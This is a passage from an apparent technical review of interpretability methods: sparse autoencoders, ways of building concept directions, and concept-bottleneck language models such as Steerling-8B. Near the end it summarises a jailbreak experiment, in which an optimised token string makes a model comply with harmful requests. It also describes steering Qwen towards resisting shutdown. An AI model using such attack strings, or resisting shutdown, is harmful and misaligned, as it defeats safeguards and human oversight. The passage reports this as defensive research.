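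Some of the instability may also come from stopping training when reconstruction error levels off, before the features have settled. In a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, while agreement between runs with different random seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Agreement was measured as the average cosine similarity between each feature's direction and its closest match in the other run, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It reached 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

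### Random baselines

A dictionary that varies with the seed could still consist of good features. Korznikov and colleagues examined whether high scores on standard tests are evidence that it does.

They began with artificial hidden states whose true features they knew. Each state had 100 entries and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some common and some very rare. The SAEs were given the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the true features and the other three found only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features found were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them and the other designs almost none. But TopK was the less stable design in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, so success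 on artificial data doesn't guarantee reproducible features in a real model.

Nobody has a list of the true features in real hidden states, so Korznikov and colleagues froze part of each of their test SAEs at random values during training and compared them with a fully trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. If the standard scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the partly frozen SAEs should score much worse.

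One version of the SAE held each decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for the fully trained SAE. Its feature descriptions scored 0.88 against 0.90, and its features worked about as well for editing single facts, such as changing the country that the model assigns to Paris without changing the language spoken there. Versions with a completely random decoder or encoder explained about 60 per cent of the variance and did worse at editing, scoring roughly 0.6 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

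The near match between the fully trained SAE and the first version is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. In a 2,304-dimensional space like Gemma 2 2B's, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given concept. The restricted decoder could therefore still learn a lot. Its encoder was unrestricted, and the naming score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines.

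With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, so the naming score can distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones. It doesn't test whether the direction a feature adds to the hidden state is related to the feature's name, which an auditor needs to know before using the feature to change the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement on SAEs themselves.

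*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a more troubling result, this time with a random language model rather than a random SAE. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers and then trained SAEs on them. In many settings, the features got naming and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. Even an untrained network tends to produce similar hidden states for the same word, so a feature can respond to that word and get an accurate name although the model has learned nothing. A good name may therefore describe a pattern in the text that the SAE would have found in almost any network.

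Defenders of SAEs have replied to this result, which first appeared in early 2025. According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen (lead author of the test suite SAEBench), Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the result as valid but thought that the naming procedure could explain part of it. Their explanation is a reason to improve the procedure, but it also implies that the scores were not measuring what people thought they were. They replied about a year before the experiments with partly random SAEs, so their reply doesn't address those experiments.

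Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two of SAEBench's measures should not be used at their standard settings, and that the others are noisier and distinguish less well between SAEs than researchers had assumed. A gap of 0.02 between a trained and a restricted SAE is therefore weak evidence either that the trained one is better or that the two are equally good.

### Checking a name against its evidence

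One response is to treat every name as a claim that needs checking. *Gated Concept Adapters* describes small modules attached to several layers of a language model. Each module turns the hidden states into a short list of scores, multiplies each score by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and combines the results across the text. The final classifier receives only these combined scores. Training uses no concept labels or names. Afterwards, two language models propose names for each dimension based on the phrases and examples that raise or lower its score, and a third judges their proposals.

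The researchers then audited 300 of these names, 100 each from models for emotions, news topics and toxic comments. An automated auditor received the name and the evidence, but not how the dimension related to the task's labels. It rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. A name passed if it scored at least 4, 4 and 3 respectively in two out of three separate audits. 65 per cent of the names passed, and 71.3 per cent did under a looser standard. Agreement between the audits was lowest for toxicity. One name that failed was "Politics", for a dimension whose evidence consisted mainly of sports and injuries, with phrases such as "knee" and "Champions League". Another name came from phrases that push the score in the opposite direction.

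At that rate, an explanation that lists ten named concepts would contain three or four names that failed the strict standard. Even the names that passed were checked only against the evidence displayed for the dimension, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' procedure uses names to predict the scores of new texts. Another limitation is that all the judges were language models.

A separate experiment tested whether the classifier uses the dimensions. When the researchers set the ten dimensions that most supported an emotion to zero, the probability of that emotion fell by an average of 28 percentage points. Setting ten random dimensions to zero lowered it by 0.1 points. Much of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the first ten for their contribution to the prediction. The largest gap, 48 points, came from a control with a single module and none of the training terms meant to make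 concepts more distinct. A large gap is therefore not evidence that the names are right.

The method also reduces accuracy somewhat. On emotions, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.52 to 0.46, mostly because of rare emotions. Starting from a model already trained for the task reduced the drop to about 0.01. On toxicity, F1 fell only from 0.716 to 0.708.

### Unmixing log-probabilities

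Checking names does nothing about the question of what a feature's value measures in the first place. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to answer it with a theorem, building on the derivation in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. For a concept such as tense, the posterior of a value, such as past, is its probability given the text so far. Under their assumptions, the hidden state is approximately

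f(x) ≈ A × (the log-posteriors of all concept values) + b,

where A is a fixed table of weights. Undoing this linear mixture should recover the log-posteriors one concept at a time.

The theorem assumes that the concepts generate both the text so far and the next token, with no other link between the two, and that the language model has learned to predict that token optimally. It has three further conditions:

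- Diversity: the output weights of different tokens vary in as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries.
- Sufficiency: the text so far determines the concepts almost completely.
- Regularity: if we know only the next token, the probabilities of the concepts are almost the same whichever token it is. The difference has to shrink towards zero as the text leaves less and less uncertainty about the concepts.

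Regularity is hard to reconcile with ordinary vocabulary, although Liu and colleagues call these assumptions mild. The topic is very probably sport if the next token is "goalkeeper" and very probably not if it is "mortgage". Regularity concerns the probabilities of all the concepts together, so a large change in one of them is enough to violate it, even if each token relates to only a few concepts and the rest stay the same, as they argue. Short or ambiguous texts will also violate sufficiency. The approximation may still be useful where the conditions fail, but experiments would have to show that.

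The theorem doesn't determine how to undo the mixture, because many different sets of components could produce the same hidden states. Liu and colleagues therefore add a sparsity requirement, as in an SAE, but they first convert the log-probabilities back into something close to probabilities and make those sparse. An SAE pushes its features towards zero, and doing this to log-probabilities would push every concept towards being present, because a probability of 0.99 has a log-probability of about −0.01, while a probability of 0.001 has one of about −6.9. The method also omits the ReLU step, since log-probabilities are negative.

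To test the components, they trained a linear classifier for each of 27 contrasts between texts that differ in a single concept, to estimate that concept's log-probability. Across five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, their best version correlated with these estimates at roughly 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, it often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its advantage was more consistent on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

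The comparison on the 27 contrasts somewhat favours the new method, because the theorem also justifies the classifier's estimates. It shows that unmixing recovers, without labels, much of what a linear probe for the same concept would find. But the components still have no names. Finding the one for tense with Liu and colleagues' test requires texts that differ only in tense, and anyone who has those can build a direction for tense without unmixing.

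## How is a direction built for a concept named in advance?

The methods for building a named-concept direction all start from a model's hidden states on texts that show the concept and texts that don't. They differ in how they turn the two groups of states into one direction, so they can give different directions for the same texts.

Suppose we want a direction for formal tone. We have two texts, each in a formal and a casual version, and each version has a hidden state with two entries.

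| Topic | Formal | Casual | Formal minus casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | (4, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Weather | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, −1) |

The first entry is 2 higher in the formal version in both pairs. The second entry rises in one pair and falls in the other, so it probably reflects something other than formality, such as length.

### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the hidden state, so its weights form a direction. If we label the formal states +1 and the casual states −1 and fit the probe by least squares, the weights are proportional to (8, 1). With weights (8, 1), the formal texts score 36 and 42 and the casual texts score 17 and 27, so a threshold of 30 separates them. The second entry gets little weight because its variance within each group is four times that of the first.

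A probe can also separate the groups by accident. With 4,096 weights to adjust, it can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts perfectly, including a random one. Researchers therefore test it on new texts and usually penalize large weights.

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues at Google used probes to explain image classifiers. They trained a linear probe to separate a network's activations on pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures. They called the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary the concept activation vector for "striped". They then calculated the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". This tests whether the network's output is sensitive to the direction, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. Because the vector depended on which random pictures they drew, they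 repeated the procedure with other random sets and rejected concepts with inconsistent results.

### Principal components and difference in means

Another method subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair and finds the first principal component of the differences. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that first subtracts the average difference from each one. In our example the average is (2, 1), which leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2). This removes what the two pairs had in common, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which lies along the second entry, the one with no consistent link to formality.

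Reversing the order of half the pairs avoids this. If we take the weather pair as casual minus formal, the differences are (2, 3) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first principal component now lies along (2, 1). The calculation doesn't determine which end is formal, so researchers choose the sign that is right for most labelled examples.

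Difference in means needs neither step. For n texts x that show the concept and m texts y that show its opposite, the direction is

v = (1/n) Σ h(x) − (1/m) Σ h(y).

The formal states average (4.5, 3) and the casual states average (2.5, 2). Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives v = (2, 1), which points towards "formal" without any weights to fit. The 1 in the second entry is the average of the differences 3 and −1. If the second entry has no real link to formality, it will shrink towards zero as we add pairs. But if formal texts are always longer, adding pairs won't remove length from the direction.

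Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a principal component can miss the concept entirely if something else varies more between the pairs, while difference in means captures the concept but also picks up everything that consistently accompanies it. They note that difference in means often did better in earlier work.

The obvious remedy for the mixing is to make the two texts in each pair as similar as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a direction for correct computer code. They introduced small faults into correct programs, so that each pair differed only in the fault. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the resulting direction separated such pairs with high accuracy, but this didn't carry over to picking the correct program from several candidate solutions.

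### Recursive Feature Machines

Probes and difference in means both summarise the data linearly. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which appeared in the journal Science in February 2026, use a predictor that can be non-linear and then extract a single direction from it. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, works as follows:

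1. Fit a predictor that estimates whether a text shows the concept from how similar its hidden state is to those of the training texts.
2. At each training state, calculate the gradient g, which lists how much the prediction would change with each entry.
3. Multiply each g by itself to form a table, g gᵀ, and average the tables into one matrix, M.
4. Use M to redefine similarity, so that differences along influential directions count for more, then refit and repeat.

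The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall. For example, if the gradients at two states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their plain average is zero, but M has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) and top eigenvector (1, 0). The method identifies the first entry as important even though its effect on the prediction changes sign. For a linear probe, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the procedure would return the direction of the probe's weights.

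UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes a study of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, subject experts and people who love a particular place. It reports that finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training examples. Newer and larger models were easier to steer.

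The training examples were prompts asking for the model's thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make it". Half began with an instruction to play someone with the trait, such as a fear of marriage, and half had no such instruction. The direction therefore contrasts the trait with its absence, but it may also include whatever the model represents when it is asked to play any role.

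A follow-up, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), showed how much the success of steering depends on the token at which the hidden state is read. In Llama 3.1 8B, every prompt ends with the same four tokens, including one marker that opens the assistant's header and another that closes it. The original study read the hidden state at the closing marker. The table gives the share of concepts steered successfully using each marker, and using the token that attended most to the role instruction, chosen separately at each layer.

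| Concept class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Lovers of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Subject experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Choosing the token by attention helped mostly with subject experts; in the other classes, the better of the two markers did about as well. The choice of token made a similar difference with linear regression, logistic regression, difference in means and principal components. When Davarmanesh and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, the success rate rose above 90 per cent.

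A failed attempt to build a direction is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the concept. The model was the same throughout, but someone who read only the closing marker would have concluded that it had no usable direction for nine fears in ten.

### Directions from generated stories

Difference in means is easy to calculate, but until recently people had to write or collect the contrasting texts for each concept. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) used language models to write these texts. It took the method from *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), which derived directions for emotions from generated stories. Korznikov, a co-author of *From Stories to Features*, is also the lead author of the SAE comparison with random baselines.

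Scherbakov and colleagues listed 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist, such as honesty and deception or accepting and resisting shutdown, chosen for their relevance to AI safety and alignment. The only human input for each pair was a one- or two-sentence description, which the researchers drafted with help from language models. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then invented setups for each pair and wrote one story per side for each setup, keeping everything but the concept as similar as possible. Each model did this for ten setups in every combination of five languages and ten genres, so each side of a pair got 1,000 stories. All 2,072,000 stories cost about $500, or $0.48 a pair.

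The researchers ran the stories through six models, the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they averaged the hidden states over each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50, and then averaged over the stories on each side. The direction is the difference between the two sides' averages. Averaging over the story avoids the need to choose one token. Presenting the stories in five prompt formats changed the directions only slightly, with average cosine similarities between about 0.90 and 0.98. Directions for verbosity and styles of reasoning changed the most, and those for comfort or violence changed the least.

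### Why the opposite is part of the definition

Difference in means subtracts one group from another, so the result depends on both. Let the first entry of a hidden state represent how pleasant a feeling is and the second how energetic. Suppose that stories about calm average (2, −2), excitement (2, 2), gloom (−2, −2) and fear (−2, 2). A direction for calm is then

- (4, 0) if the opposite is gloom,
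- (0, −4) if the opposite is excitement,
- (4, −4) if the opposite is fear.

The direction that contrasts calm with gloom is perpendicular to the one that contrasts calm with excitement, although both would be labelled "calm". On the first direction, an excited text scores 4 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 8, the same as a calm one, so an auditor who saw only the label would mistake the excited text for a calm one.

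Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted from each emotion the average of all the others. If the others are gloom and fear, their average is (−2, 0), and the direction for calm becomes (4, −2), which is mostly about pleasantness. Adding another emotion to the list would change the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that this shift toward pleasantness happens in practice because most of the other emotions on such a list are negative. They therefore treat a direction as representing a pair of concepts rather than a single one.

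But naming an opposite doesn't guarantee that the direction captures the intended contrast. In one of their examples, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards calm, with fear as the opposite, and asked whether the future would be better than today. The reply began with "I'm excited to share". One reply is weak evidence, but we would expect it if the direction ran mainly from unpleasant to pleasant.

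### Stability and transfer

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how many stories it takes to build a direction. They measured classification by AUROC, the probability that a random story from the concept's side scores higher than one from the antagonist's side, so 0.5 is chance. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories was 0.81–0.93, depending on the model, but two directions built from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories per side, AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and cosine similarity to 0.91–0.93.

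A simple model explains this pattern by treating each direction as the true difference plus an independent random error. If r is the error's squared length divided by that of the true difference, two such directions have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + r). A similarity of 0.43 at 8 stories implies r = 1.33. With 16 times as many stories, r falls to 0.083 and the predicted similarity rises to 0.92. At 8 stories, each direction would have a similarity of √0.43, or 0.66, to the true difference, which is enough to sort most stories correctly.

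When the researchers split the full set into halves of 500 stories per side, the two resulting directions had a median similarity of 0.994 to 0.995. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agree far less. But both halves contained stories by the same two language models, Qwen and DeepSeek. When one direction was built from Qwen's stories and the other from DeepSeek's, the median similarity was only 0.865 to 0.873. The number of stories can't explain most of this drop, so part of each direction must reflect how a particular model writes or interprets the concept. Eldagla and colleagues also found that their named directions depended on which model generated the text.

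Changing the generator hardly affected classification. Directions built from one generator's stories classified the other's stories with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. The median was 0.997 to 0.999 for a language left out when building the direction, and 0.999 to 1.000 for a left-out genre. However, all the test stories were still generated from the same list of concept descriptions, with the same instructions to contrast the two sides.

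Some pairs needed many more stories than others to give a stable direction. Truthfulness and lying, loyalty and betrayal, egoism and altruism, and goal alignment and goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5 per cent in every model tested. Directions generally settled faster when the two sides used different words, and the difference in vocabulary alone had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with how well directions from separate samples agreed. Some of the directions that settled quickly may therefore partly reflect vocabulary. Auditors will often care most about slow pairs such as truthfulness and lying, where stories on the two sides can use nearly the same words.

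### Finding the concepts in natural text

Scherbakov and colleagues tested the directions outside the stories on 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. For each side of each pair, they selected the 128 items with the strongest readings in each collection and marked the words around the five strongest tokens in each item. An item passed if another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged that at least one marked excerpt clearly expressed the concept.

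Every pair had at least one verified example in each model family, and between 1,025 and 1,030 of the 1,036 had at least 16 in one of the two collections. About half of the selected items passed. Formality and casualness were easy to find, while memory errors in code were rare. These figures cover only the top-ranked items, so they don't measure how many examples of a concept the directions missed among the other 127,000 or so. It would also help to know how often an arbitrary direction passes, since common themes will turn up by chance and each item gets several attempts.

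The judge was also given the direction's answer, because its instructions named both sides and specified which one each marked passage was supposed to express. The researchers could swap the names in a random half of the cases to test whether the judge detects the swap or mostly accepts whatever label it receives.

In a smaller test, the researchers repeated an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues in which a user reports taking a painkiller and only the dose changes. They added two more medicines and a control in which only the number of steps walked changes. Some directions responded more strongly as the doses rose but barely reacted to the number of steps. However, the researchers had picked the two best of 1,036 directions for each model by this criterion, so the weak response to steps is partly a result of the selection.

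### Steering with the directions

For the steering test, gpt-oss-120b wrote neutral prompts on the theme of each pair, and the researchers kept 24 for each of 1,035 pairs. They left out one pair, about child sexual abuse material, because gpt-oss-120b produced no usable prompts for it. At every token of the reply, they scaled the direction or its reverse to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 times the length of a typical hidden state and added it to the hidden state.

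The same model then rated each reply from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. A reply rated 1, 2 and 1 scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.2. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. Averages like these can come from many mediocre replies or from a mixture of excellent ones and failures.

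Stronger steering expressed the concept more clearly but made the replies less relevant and less fluent. At the highest strength, 47 per cent of Qwen's replies were highly repetitive when the researchers steered towards the antagonist, and 16.6 per cent when they steered the other way. Gemma's figures were 1.9 and 0.6 per cent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards resistance and asked whether it was fine to shut it down in one minute, it refused and then produced a string of sentences beginning "I do not have any", which is hard to read as evidence of a wish to survive.

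An experiment with jailbreaks used random directions as a control. The attack added a string of apparently meaningless tokens to harmful requests, optimised to make the model comply. The researchers found the five concept directions along which this string shifted the hidden state most, and steered the opposite way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Qwen's replies fell from 0.527 to 0.079, but random directions of the same length lowered it to 0.377, about a third of the full effect. Llama's score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions barely changed it. The attack hardly worked on Gemma even without steering. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 0.6 per cent.

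Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can also come from a nearby or correlated direction, so it doesn't prove that the named concept is active. Their evidence also relies heavily on gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the steering prompts, judged the replies and verified the natural examples. If its labels reflect an unusual definition of sycophancy, for instance, the detection and steering tests will share that error, which human ratings of a sample would reveal.

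All six models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the settings may not carry over to larger ones. Davarmanesh and colleagues found the strongest signs of their concepts in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, personas and love of a place appeared in two bands, roughly layers 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. Scherbakov and colleagues used only the middle third of the layers in their main steering test, which would leave out the later band in that 80-layer model. In the jailbreak experiment, they steered at about 80 per cent of the model's depth.

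## How does a language model trained to compute with named concepts work?

A developer can ensure that a model uses named concepts in at least one step of its computation by building a score for each concept into the model and training it with those scores in place.

### From classifying images to writing text

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It maps an input to scores for named concepts, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, might turn a photograph into scores for "red wings" and "hooked beak" and combine them to choose a species. If the model misses a hooked beak, a person can correct the score and get a new prediction. Training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the species, and training uses a separate loss for each.

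This works when a short list of concepts determines the answer, which is rare in text generation. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" might both score 1 for "geography" and "capital cities" and 0 for every other concept. If the output layer receives only these scores, it has to give "Paris" the same probability in both cases. Adding a concept for each country would fix this example, but no list can cover every name, number and spelling in ordinary text.

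In 2024, Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and her co-authors proposed adding a second channel of unnamed concepts to generative models. The model learns these to capture whatever the list of named concepts omits. An extra loss pushes the two sets of directions towards being perpendicular. The unnamed concepts can distinguish France from Italy, for example, but they are latent dimensions.

### Adding a concept layer to a finished model

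In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) add named concepts to an existing model. They run each concept's name or description through the first part of the model and use the resulting hidden state, scaled to length one, as the concept's direction. A new layer then projects every hidden state onto these directions and rebuilds it from the scores. In the example from the first section, the layer would turn (3, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 0) and discard the residual. Bidusa and Markovitch then briefly train the later layers to reproduce the original model's internal states from this reduced input.

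They tested the method on a small sentence encoder with a 384-dimensional hidden state, using 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category system, so at most 100 of the 384 dimensions remain. New classifiers trained on the encoder's output were about as accurate as before, scoring 91.8 per cent on news topics (previously 91.6) and 90.4 per cent on Yelp reviews (previously 90.8). With the original classifier, accuracy on the reviews fell to 87.7 per cent, or to 89.5 per cent when they chose the concepts for that dataset.

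These results give little evidence about the names, because the rebuilt state depends only on the space that the directions span. Any other 100 directions with the same span would give the same accuracy. Bidusa and Markovitch also didn't compare their concepts with 100 random directions. Their list for the reviews included "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai", which are unlikely to have helped much as concepts.

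The names do matter when somebody edits a score. Lowering the "Economy" score changed the model's classification of some reviews that complained about prices from negative to positive, though the paper doesn't report how many unrelated reviews changed classification too. It leaves text generation to future work.

### How Atlas produces the concepts

Guide Labs trained its language model Steerling-8B with a concept module from the start. The company released the weights in February 2026 with an announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues later described the model in detail. No existing list of concepts was broad enough to label the training data, so the company built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

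1. Sample 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Have a language model tag each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases for its topic, purpose, tone and so on. This gave about 14 million different tags.
3. Group the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together, and discard about 17,000 clusters that a language model rates as incoherent.
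4. Have a language model write a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates.
5. Train a smaller model to recognise the concepts, and use it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 come from the clusters, and the rest from fixed lists of roughly 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts because the list reflects the content of the training text. An auditor looking for deception or power-seeking would probably want more than eight alignment labels and need fewer for mathematics.

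Label quality falls at each stage. A language model rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the smaller model's labels. Human ratings on small matched samples were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so these averages may be slightly too low.

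### Can people recover the names?

A language model can write a fluent name for almost any cluster, so Madsen and colleagues wanted to find out whether people recognise the same concepts. They listed the words that are unusually common in each concept's chunks. For example, if "ballot" appears in 10 per cent of one concept's chunks and 0.1 per cent of all chunks, it is 100 times as common in that concept's chunks and ranks high on the list.

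Nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed one concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of the responses and judged the words incoherent in 17 per cent.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written each name. Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by people in the first stage averaged 3.50. The names of different concepts with similar meanings averaged 2.72, and those of neighbours in a library classification averaged 2.08.

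The names are evidently not arbitrary. But the language model was given 50 to 100 tags for each concept it named, while people had only the word list, so it isn't surprising that its names scored higher. The 34 concepts are also only 0.1 per cent of the library. Since the word lists come from labelled text, the study tests whether the names fit the training labels, not whether Steerling-8B learned a matching concept.

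### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens. It works through blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. After the last layer, the concept module splits the hidden state h at each position into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part, k̂, is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept has an embedding, which is a direction the model learns during training, and a score between 0 and 1. It contributes its embedding multiplied by its score. The unknown part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 101,000 unnamed concepts. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

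We can use the earlier hidden state (3, 1, 2) and a token with output weights (1, 0, 2), whose logit is 7. Suppose there are two known concepts and one unknown concept.

| Part | Score | Embedding | Part of hidden state | Contribution to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 0.9 | (2, 0, 1) | (1.8, 0, 0.9) | 3.6 |
| Formal tone | 0.5 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Unknown concept | 0.8 | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.4, 0, 0.8) | 2.0 |
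| Residual | – | – | (0.3, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Total | | | (3, 1, 2) | 7.0 |

If we set the score for legal language to zero and leave the other parts unchanged, the logit falls by exactly 3.6, to 3.4. We can predict this effect without a separate probe or approximation, which is an advantage over directions extracted after training.

However, the three parts would add up to h for any choice of concepts, even with random embeddings or shuffled names, because the residual is whatever remains. With the residual included, the output weights receive the same hidden state as they would without the split.

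An earlier, stricter version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), passed only k̂ + û to the output weights, so it lost information that didn't fit into a known or unknown concept. In the released design, training has to keep the residual small and make the scores match their names.

### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is low when the model gives the masked tokens high probability.

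The second, the concept loss, compares the scores with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, while the model computes a score at every token. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once, treating the scores as independent probabilities. If a chunk has three masked tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.78.

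The model can reach this value by detecting the concept mainly at one token, as here, or by giving 150 tokens a score of 0.01 each. The loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a good value is no evidence that the model has located the concept within the chunk. The loss also treats every missing label as an absence, although Atlas never checks that a concept is absent.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the embeddings of the concepts in the labels. If it matched perfectly, there would be no residual when the known scores agree with the labels. A perfect match is hard because, to save parameters, the model builds all 101,000 unknown embeddings from 256 shared directions. The unknown part can therefore vary in only 256 dimensions, while the paper's figures for this saving imply that h has about 4,000. Anything the known concepts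 miss outside those 256 dimensions has to go into the residual.

The fourth loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, to discourage the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the parts add linearly in the logit. The two parts can still depend on each other non-linearly.

They also argue that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own embedding. But about 135,000 embeddings share roughly 4,000 dimensions, so most of them can't be perpendicular. If two named concepts overlap, different combinations of their scores can produce nearly the same hidden state, and the labels have to determine which combination the model learns.

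### Teacher forcing

Early in training, the concept scores are nearly random, and a language model that had to rely on them would learn slowly. The language-modelling loss could also push extra information into a score, causing leakage. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by training the concept predictor separately and giving the rest of the model the correct concept labels.

Steerling-8B's training sometimes replaces the predicted known part with the sum of the embeddings for the concepts in the labels, which is called teacher forcing. The probability of this replacement starts at 1 and falls to 0.5. It goes no lower because, in small trials, a lower minimum made the concept embeddings match their names less well without improving the language model.

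The unknown part has no labels, so training sometimes replaces it with its ideal value, h minus the labelled concepts. When training also replaces the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, the two parts add up to h. Both replacements have probability 1 at the start of training, so the language-modelling loss is computed from the ordinary hidden state. The loss pushes the model to predict through its own concept scores only later in training.

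### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues track four measures on held-out text. Concept loss and independence loss are the second and fourth training losses, and lower is better for both. Concept contribution is the share of the logit that comes from the known and unknown parts together. Known concept alignment measures whether a known concept's embedding raises the logits of suitable tokens. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens it raises most match the concept's name and description.

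They measured these properties in many smaller models and used two formulas to predict them for Steerling-8B, one based on training compute alone and the other on the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

| Measure | Steerling-8B | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
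| Concept contribution | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

All four measures improved with compute across the smaller models. Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than the first formula predicted, which the paper presents as a favourable surprise. But it was about two and a half times what the second formula predicted, and the second formula fitted the smaller models better. Independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking and less teacher forcing.

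A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The Atlas labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The announcement's AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts is more informative.

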